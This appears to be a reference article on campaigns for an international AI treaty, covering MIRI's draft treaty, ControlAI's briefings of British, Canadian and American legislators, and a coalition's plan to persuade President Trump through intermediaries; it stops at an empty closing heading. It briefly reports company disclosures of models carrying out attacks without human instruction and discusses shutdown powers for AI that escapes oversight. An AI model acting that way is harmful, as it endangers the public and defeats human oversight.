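# Persuading AI company heads and government officials to back an international AI treaty

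## What the strategy is and what kind of treaty it seeks

Several campaign groups want governments to negotiate a binding international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. Some of these groups think the quickest way to get a treaty is to persuade a small number of people: legislators, the advisers of presidents and prime ministers, and the chief executives of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* explains that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more loosely, as its preferred name for AI in general.

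### Targeted persuasion and its neighbours

Targeted persuasion is private or direct outreach to specific people who have power over a decision. It usually takes the form of a briefing, a meeting in which campaigners explain a risk to an official or legislator and ask for a specific act, such as signing a statement or adding a clause to a bill. Mass campaigning puts pressure on the same decision-makers through the public, with petitions, advertising, marches and messages from constituents. Decision-makers risk losing votes or reputation if they ignore it, so a minister may give way to a large march without agreeing with the marchers. A briefing doesn't carry that threat, so it has to change the listener's mind or give a listener who already agrees something to do.

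Commercial lobbyists also seek private meetings, often with the same officials. They speak for a firm or an industry with money at stake, and they can point to jobs, investment and tax revenue. Campaigners for an AI treaty can offer very little of that kind, so they may seem less self-interested but have less to bargain with.

Targeted persuasion also differs from Track II diplomacy, in which scientists, scholars and retired officials from rival states meet unofficially to explore terms that their governments cannot yet discuss. Their talks bind nobody, and they speak mainly to each other, whereas targeted persuasion is aimed at people who hold office or run a company. The two can still help each other, since a text that experts have worked out gives a persuaded official something to propose.

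### The premise and the chain of links

The case for the strategy is roughly that few people decide whether a state opens treaty talks, most of them have never had the risk explained to them, and persuading a few could start negotiations. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made the second claim in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, writing that most policymakers do not take the danger seriously because they have heard only AI executives' stories of profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make the other two claims in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They argue that a coalition starting with the United States and China would probably be enough to govern AI development worldwide. They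 concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but believe that leaders who understood the risk would find the political will.

That last step is a belief, and some of the evidence in the same work fits poorly with it. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2015 called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Both men kept building AI, which Scher and colleagues explain as a collective action problem, since a company that stops alone falls behind while its rivals continue. If they are right, more explanation will do little to move the heads of these companies, who need assurance about their rivals. The natural request is then a conditional commitment to slow or stop if named rivals do the same.

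Governments can bind every company on their territory at once, which solves the problem at home, but they face it again with other states. A leader can also accept that AI poses some danger and still reject a treaty. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has said that AI has "some bad elements" and needs watching, while opposing "any form of globalist regulation". A briefing therefore has to show both that the risk is real and that a treaty is the right response.

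Between a first meeting and a treaty that works lie seven links:

1. Access: a campaigner gets time with someone who has power over the decision, or with someone that person trusts.
2. Belief: the listener comes to think that the risk is serious and that a treaty would reduce it.
3. Public commitment: the listener says so on the record.
4. Government action: a government adopts the aim as policy and puts officials to work on it.
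5. Negotiation: rival governments agree on a text.
6. Ratification: each signatory gives the domestic approval by which it accepts the treaty as binding.
7. Compliance: the parties keep to the terms and use verification, the means of checking on one another, to confirm it.

The chances multiply along such a chain. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the whole chain would succeed about 8% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and a shock such as a major AI accident could move a government through several steps in a month. But the same shock would make the campaign's contribution harder to see. The right measure of a campaign is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A legislator who signs a statement after a briefing, for example, might have signed it anyway.

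### Treaties, declarations and pledges

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once it is in force. Signing one is a much smaller step than joining it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that a signature signals support for a treaty's aims and that, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the basic law on treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. States get credit for signing immediately, but they take on full obligations only when they ratify the treaty, which can require a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries and new domestic rules.

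The only binding treaty on AI so far is not in force, and it would not do what the campaigners want if it were. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its 21 signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and by late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one, by the European Union. Its purpose is to make the use of AI consistent with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026). Private companies do most of the frontier development, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects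 exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

Other international instruments are weaker than a treaty. A political declaration is a joint statement by states that creates no legal duty. Governments have issued declarations at AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and in September 2026 a group of heads of state added "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) is a response to that call from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The United States and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) but have produced no treaty. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António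 Guterres, was still asking states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of advanced AI.

States take no part in a voluntary company pledge, except sometimes as witnesses. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company asked its rivals to make the same commitment, and that it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Keeping a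 pledge does put a company at a disadvantage, while a company that breaks one answers to no court or inspector under the pledge itself, and either can change the terms. In the same week, Amodei asked for firmer rules in the form of legislation requiring risk assessments and independent testing, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* describes. A national law of that kind would bind his American competitors, but binding Chinese companies would require an agreement between states or a matching Chinese law.

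### What campaigners want a treaty to contain

The requests vary widely. Brakel wants immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. His colleague Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks for an outright prohibition. In the version he set out in Persuasion, each party would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence at home, and the parties would check on each other under a "trust but verify" regime. They would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to build it.

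A ban on superintelligence alone would be difficult to apply because nobody can say in advance which training run would produce it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared this to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. MIRI's fifteen-article draft treaty of November 2025 therefore also prohibits development that approaches superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and counts any unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits as an attempt to create it. Scher and colleagues say that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numerical thresholds are guesses that need study.

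The United States and China would lead the agreement as the initial members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body beneath the Council. Any state could join, but with little say. The Council could amend the text on its own authority, and would have to consider other parties' proposals but not adopt them. The incentive to join would be access to AI chips, which members could buy and operate under supervision. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

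The limits on training rest on a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Total FLOP in the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
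| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Ban |

This proposal is stricter than a freeze. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. To make the ceiling enforceable, the parties would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. The limit is 16 because of how long a hidden cluster just under it would take to train a model. At half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

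Hardware restrictions alone would not hold for long, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical improvement of about three times a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so runs small enough to go unsupervised could reach the capability of those the treaty prohibits. Article VIII therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, training spread across scattered sites, alternatives to machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery stays legal. In August 2025, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of an earlier version of the plan. Research is harder to monitor than chips, which are bulky and come from very few factories, because a new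 algorithm may need only a few people and ordinary computers. To verify the ban, the draft relies on auditors inside selected organisations, interviews with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers.

A Coalition Technical Body would handle day-to-day supervision, under a director-general appointed by the Executive Council. It would track chips from the factory onwards, monitor what declared data centres do with them, and keep the list of approved training techniques. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change a threshold for thirty days. The main weakness is that challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to also run their own verification, using satellites and intelligence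 services, and this would probably have to provide most of the assurance between the two countries.

The penalties go well beyond those of an ordinary treaty. Article XII would allow a party to sabotage or bomb facilities that it credibly believes another state, whether or not a member, is using to build superintelligence. It could do so after trying sanctions and diplomacy, or sooner in an emergency, and other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A state could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

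Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their draft treaty does not exist, and that delay would weaken the plan. The draft mainly controls training, because they judged that the AI systems of mid-2025 could not do much to advance AI research themselves. Once systems can, governments would also have to police how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. In the meantime, they outline a staged approach. The American and Chinese heads of state would first make a joint declaration, and early work on tracking chips would begin. Confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and binding limits would come last. A campaigner who wants the whole draft can therefore begin by asking an official for something much smaller.

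## Briefing legislators one by one

In December 2024 Miotti's group, ControlAI, began asking British legislators it had never met for meetings about superintelligence. Under its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI drafts policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead up to it. It then tries to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position.

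### How the method works

ControlAI's work with legislators has five stages. Staff first approach politicians without an introduction or any earlier contact. They brief those who agree to meet, usually one-on-one, on the risk that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and then ask them to sign a short statement. Staff encourage those who sign to speak publicly, and finally to use their powers in parliament, for example by calling a debate or proposing an amendment to a bill. The method covers the first three links of the chain (access, belief and public commitment) and is meant to lead to the fourth, government action.

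Andrea Miotti (2026) describes briefing lawmakers on the risk of extinction "without mincing words". Many had never heard of the risk before the meeting. A more cautious campaigner might begin with a familiar problem such as cyberattacks and hope to get to extinction later.

The UK statement is milder than the briefing. Its first paragraph reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The next contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The last calls on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement doesn't mention a treaty or a ban, so a legislator who thinks national rules are enough can sign it. Signatories don't strictly have to agree that reducing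 extinction risk is a priority either, because the statement only reports that other people have said so.

### Results in the UK

The most detailed figures come from a comparison by lgonza (a username) and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026, about sixteen months after the first contacts, 125 legislators had signed the statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Roughly 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had therefore signed.

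ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees during this period, and about three of them worked on briefing UK politicians. They held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign when their meeting began, about 48.5% went on to sign.

At that rate, 160 meetings, each with a different politician, would have produced about 78 signatures. More than 40 other people would then have signed by email or before a briefing began, and lgonza leaves such people out of the conversion rate. The rate is a poor guide to how persuasive a briefing is, because legislators who agree to discuss human extinction with a group they have never heard of are probably more curious or more worried than those who ignore the request. Only an experiment that randomly chose who got a briefing could separate the effect of the meeting from the views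 people brought to it.

ControlAI also does some mass campaigning. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. The British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to meet, which the estimate doesn't include. Even so, most of the signatures came through direct contact.

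ControlAI counts two debates in the House of Lords among its results. Some peers went much further than the statement. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international agreement prohibiting it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is close to what campaigners want from a treaty, but a Lords debate of this kind does not bind ministers.

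### Canada, Germany and the United States

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works. Andrea Miotti reports that in Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, the number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

ControlAI's work in Canada produced the fastest results for the number of staff involved. One employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and a cross-party group of MPs signed a statement. The Canadian Parliament also held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which ControlAI attributes to its work. Miotti and a colleague testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The hearings put the argument on the parliamentary record, though most of these witnesses were already campaigning on the issue. ControlAI has since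 launched a Canadian campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a much larger request than the one in the UK statement. This work had not led to a treaty by December 2026.

In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Those 18 are about 3% of Congress's 535 voting members. Aides can pass an argument on, and they often write what a member says about a subject, but they cannot vote. ControlAI also makes a more direct request of American legislators, asking them for a global prohibition on superintelligence. It refuses to support measures that do not address extinction, such as a moratorium on building data centres.

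### Comparison with other British campaigns

It is difficult to judge 125 signatures on their own, so lgonza and the co-author compared them with the results of eight other British campaigns. The campaigns varied in method, size and political setting, but all were well known and fairly successful. They are therefore a harder test for ControlAI than typical campaigns would be, but they can't be used to estimate an average success rate.

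| Campaign and starting year | What people signed or joined | Number and time taken | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Statement on superintelligence and regulation | 125 legislators in 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Support for the Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers in 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Call for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs in 12 months | 3–5 |
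| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Broad environmental principles | Over 130 MPs at its peak, over 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs in 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | Online pledge | 1,152 local councillors in 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | Pledge by voters | 223,737 voters in 12 months | Unknown |
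| Results UK (1986) | Membership of parliamentary groups | Over 375 parliamentarians in 40 years | 6–8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 10–20 |

The authors conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of the campaigns compared, and with fewer resources. But that ranking depends on who is counted, because ControlAI's total includes peers and devolved legislators, while several other totals include only MPs. Counting only MPs, ControlAI signed up about 35 a year. Zero Hour averaged the same with one or two parliamentary staff, the People's Pledge averaged 87, and the Big Ask about 118. A fairer summary is that ControlAI matched a good climate campaign in the Commons while also recruiting in the Lords and three other legislatures.

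ControlAI's similar pace is more impressive because it was an unknown group with a much less familiar subject and fewer advantages. When it started, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. Before the People's Pledge launched, a YouGov poll had found that 61% of the public favoured a referendum. The campaign had a wealthy donor as its chairman, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

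The bigger difficulty is that the signatures mean different things. The Big Ask collected names on an Early Day Motion, which MPs sign to show support and which rarely leads to a debate. Supporters of Zero Hour endorsed a particular bill, with a text that opponents could attack. lgonza rates the commitment that ControlAI asks for as "high", the same as Zero Hour's, but ControlAI's signatories endorsed regulation in general, which the UK had already promised, according to the statement. A Labour MP could therefore sign without contradicting the party. The rating is a judgement, and the people making it disclose a conflict of interest. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft.

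Recruiting legislators is also far from passing a law. The Big Ask is the clearest legislative success in the table, since the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, three and a half years after the campaign's launch. But the campaign had persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and had built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The People's Pledge, which contributed to the eventual referendum, also relied on public pressure. ControlAI's record shows that briefings can recruit legislators without such a movement, but neither the Big Ask nor the People's Pledge shows that legislators recruited that way can change the law.

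Ministers control most of the time available for legislation in the Commons, and they hear far more from companies than from campaigners. Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. The comparison with ControlAI is uneven, as lgonza accepts, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers (members who hold no government post). Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. Still, the figures show that ControlAI had little access to the people who could get a bill passed.

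### From signatures to British law

ControlAI's supporters made their first attempt at legislation on 18 March 2026, when a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12), to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and eleven MPs backed it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* notes that the government did not endorse it.

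NC12 would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, when an AI-related security failure posed a "catastrophic risk". Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which gives the full text, lists large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life as catastrophic. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse its use. A minister who gave such an order would have had to explain it to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have gone to the High Court if the government stepped in to enforce the rules. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*,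 NC12's definition of superintelligence could have been the first in law. It depends on whether a system can threaten national security and escape human oversight, not on whether it outperforms people at cognitive tasks.

MPs debated NC12 with the other amendments on 16 June but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists only three amendments that went to a vote, all of which were defeated. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the peers' call for emergency powers in early September. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government resisted, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

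Ministers then proposed changes of their own. An amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The bill was still not law at the start of December. ControlAI can fairly claim some credit for NC12, and perhaps for getting Parliament to discuss emergency powers. Its claim to the October proposals is weaker, because ministers had reasons to act that didn't depend on a briefing: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents showing that their models could carry out attacks without human instruction.

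Sobel's next proposal came much closer to a treaty. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has the stated purpose of preventing the development of superintelligence within the UK. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that the bill would also restrict the technologies that lead up to superintelligence and have the UK lead negotiations on an international agreement. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely pass because they get so little parliamentary time.

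The government refused to support the bill on the day it appeared. It was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, asking him to back the bill anyway and to seek an international agreement through the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20. The signatories of the letter, which ControlAI published, included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, and it had not become law by December.

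Some of the letter's second request has since become government policy. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for it, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but does not propose a ban on superintelligence. It is hard to judge how much credit ControlAI can claim for this. Sobel had also argued publicly that AI safety must be part of the G20 presidency, and more than 70 colleagues had put the idea to Burnham in writing. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the evidence Burnham cited was a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute. A cyberattack had also forced services at the work and pensions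 ministry offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

On 19 November, Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that he planned to ask for binding rules and for British leadership on an international agreement through the G20. These requests closely match ControlAI's. But Lake credited his own party with being at the forefront of the issue, and by November the summer's incidents had given any MP good reason to ask for a debate.

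### The American bill

The strictest proposal came from the US Congress, where ControlAI had done much less work. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Common Dreams reports that the definition also covers AI capable of overthrowing the federal government.

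The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that "advanced" would generally mean a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release ones they had not yet deployed. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, which Global News compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

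In November both versions were still in committee. The week they were introduced, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", meaning AI in general. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Yet Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the party's plans for AI were still unclear and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel that would take over part of their work. The bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto them, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override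 a veto.

ControlAI has a weak claim to credit for this bill. Sanders said the "most knowledgeable scientists in our country" developed it, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it publicly. ControlAI had met members and their staff, and its supporters had sent many messages to Congress. This may have made some offices more receptive, but it is a much smaller contribution than writing the text, which ControlAI did for Sobel.

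### Are the signatures cheap?

Signature counts are a weak measure of support because legislators risk almost nothing by signing. The UK statement is short and general, and asking for a regulation that the UK has already promised doesn't endanger a ministerial career. Measuring a campaign's support would require placing legislators on a scale, from those who are merely aware of the risk to champions who devote time to it and stake their reputations on it. One think-tank head who briefs officials tried this for the US Congress in mid-2026. About 40 members, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of it, but that put them only on the lowest two levels. Roughly three were much higher, at the level of senators such as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had introduced a bill to make companies test advanced systems before release.

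The British numbers shrink similarly. Of the 125 signatories in May, about 46 were MPs. Only eleven MPs had backed NC12, and some of them may not have been signatories. Sobel, who drafted the amendment and then introduced the bill, is the one clear champion. A single champion can still matter a great deal because one MP can put a bill before Parliament, so the 160 meetings worked if their purpose was to find someone like Sobel.

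Andrea Miotti would accept part of the objection, since he argues that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction". He sees awareness as only the first stage, followed by a coalition of informed governments, then national bans and international agreements. ControlAI also wants legislators to know that their colleagues know about the risk. On this view, a signature is useful even if the signatory has little conviction, because an MP who fears ridicule for talking about extinction can point to a hundred others who have signed a statement about it.

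The September letter is the best evidence that some of this support is more than politeness. Its Labour signatories publicly asked their own prime minister for a ban that his government had rejected three days earlier, which took more courage than signing the original statement. The letter also included a call for an international agreement, which the statement did not. But signing it did not require anyone to vote against their party. Conservative supporters of an EU referendum had to decide whether to do that in October 2011, when 81 of the party's MPs defied their leadership to vote for one. ControlAI's supporters in the Commons did not face that choice because NC12 never came to a vote.

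## Reaching a head of government through advisers and friends

Most legislators who sign a statement on superintelligence have no say over treaty talks. In the United States, the president decides whether to open them. He can also sign or scrap executive orders, which direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress. Campaigners are unlikely to get a meeting with him by writing to his office, which is how ControlAI approaches backbench MPs. They can instead try to persuade the people he already listens to.

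### The reasoning and the steps

An intermediary offers access and trust. Some advisers see a president every day and some friends can phone him, while a stranger with a good argument may never get a meeting. A leader is also more likely to take an unwelcome claim seriously when it comes from someone whose loyalty he doesn't doubt. But the campaigner loses control of the message. An adviser will pass on a shorter version, at a time that suits the adviser, and may mix it with other requests.

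Campaigners start by mapping the leader's circle, which can include donors, broadcasters and religious figures as well as officials. They then profile each person, noting what they have said about AI, what else they care about and whom they trust. This profiling raises ethical objections. Most members of the circle are almost as hard to reach as the leader, so campaigners next look for people who can introduce them, such as a former colleague or a senior aide who can get a letter read. They tailor the case to each listener, so an investor and a religious conservative may hear quite different arguments for the same treaty. Finally, several persuaded people approach the leader together, because the next visitor can easily undo one person's influence.

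Approaching a dozen people at once improves the odds, but only if the attempts would fail for different reasons. One person may be too busy and another may dislike the messenger, but a third can still agree. If the obstacle is the leader's own view, all the attempts will probably fail.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an Italian non-profit, has set out to do all this with President Trump. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, convened it in July 2024. It has ten member organisations, one full-time employee and no office. It is named after the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to place nuclear technology under international control. The coalition wants the United States and China to lead a binding AI treaty before superintelligence arrives.

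The coalition concentrates on Trump because it thinks no AI treaty will work unless both the United States and China join, and Xi Jinping has called for global governance of AI since 2023. That leaves Trump as the main obstacle, and the coalition believes about a dozen people could persuade him. The claim about Xi is the weak point in this argument, because a call for global governance commits him to very little, and certainly not to the foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres that MIRI's draft treaty would require. Even if Trump agreed to a treaty, China might not. Still, no treaty of this kind can go ahead during Trump's term without his consent, so the coalition is right that somebody has to obtain it.

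The main product so far is a 356-page Strategic Memo, whose version 2.6 came out on 30 December 2025. It draws on more than 660 sources to profile at least 14 people who might influence Trump's AI policy, and sets out a persuasion strategy for each. It also covers how states might negotiate and enforce the treaty, and how enough of the 14 might come to agree. In late January 2026 Guerreschi asked donors for introductions to twelve people:

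- Vice President JD Vance and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence
- the AI executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Elon Musk
- the investor Peter Thiel and the political strategist Steve Bannon
- the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan
- Pope Leo XIV

The plan was for three or four such people to coordinate a private pitch to Trump before a summit with Xi that the coalition expected in April. They would present the treaty as his signature achievement and as "peace through strength", and point out that the United States proposed the Baruch Plan on the day he was born.

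### What the coalition reports and what it shows

The memo and the coalition's open letters are public. The figures on meetings and contacts come from Guerreschi, who gave them in updates that asked donors for more money.

Guerreschi reports that a tour of Silicon Valley and Washington in October 2025 produced more than 85 contacts, against a forecast of 15 to 20. Of these, 23 were staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 18 were "engagements" with people in national security, and more than 40 were in neither group. The numbers vary between accounts. An update a few weeks earlier listed at least 26 meetings with company staff. In an online exchange, Guerreschi described the 85 contacts as meetings, and counted eight national security contacts and four intelligence officials rather than 18 engagements. A contact can be a handshake or an hour's conversation, so all of these counts may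 be honest, but they are not a reliable measure of the trip.

The tour's contacts were also with people around the targets, not the targets themselves. The company staff included senior advisers to two targets, and the coalition says it found people who could introduce it to two of its ten primary targets. It left letters with staff at three AI companies for the heads of those companies. None of this shows that a target read a letter or heard the argument, let alone took it to Trump.

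Much of the plan for 2026 did not happen on time.

| Planned in January 2026 | Reported by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version 3.0 of the memo by 30 January, later mid-February | Version 2.9 in August, with 3.0 still in draft |
| A second tour in February, later March and April, taking in Washington, Rome and the area around Trump's Florida home | No second tour; a first round-table meeting in Washington in September |
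| Five to eight substantive meetings with the targets themselves | "Working channels" to four of twelve "power brokers" |
| A coordinated private pitch to Trump around April | An open letter to Trump on 12 May |
| Two or three new staff | A part-time chief operating officer |

The coalition's strongest claim is that it has working channels to four of the twelve. This claim is hard to assess, because a working channel could be a friend who will raise the subject at dinner or an assistant who answers emails. After two years of work, the coalition's updates to donors had not reported a meeting with any of the people it had named.

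Guerreschi blames the delays on a lack of money. He wanted at least $100,000 by the end of February to hire staff, but in June he reported a new grant of $45,000, too little to host the Washington event as he had hoped. He complained that fundraising took up far too much of his time. The missed plans are weak evidence against the method, since one employee could hardly have carried them out, but they show how much work it takes to get from an outer circle of contacts to the people who matter.

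### Can anyone persuade Trump?

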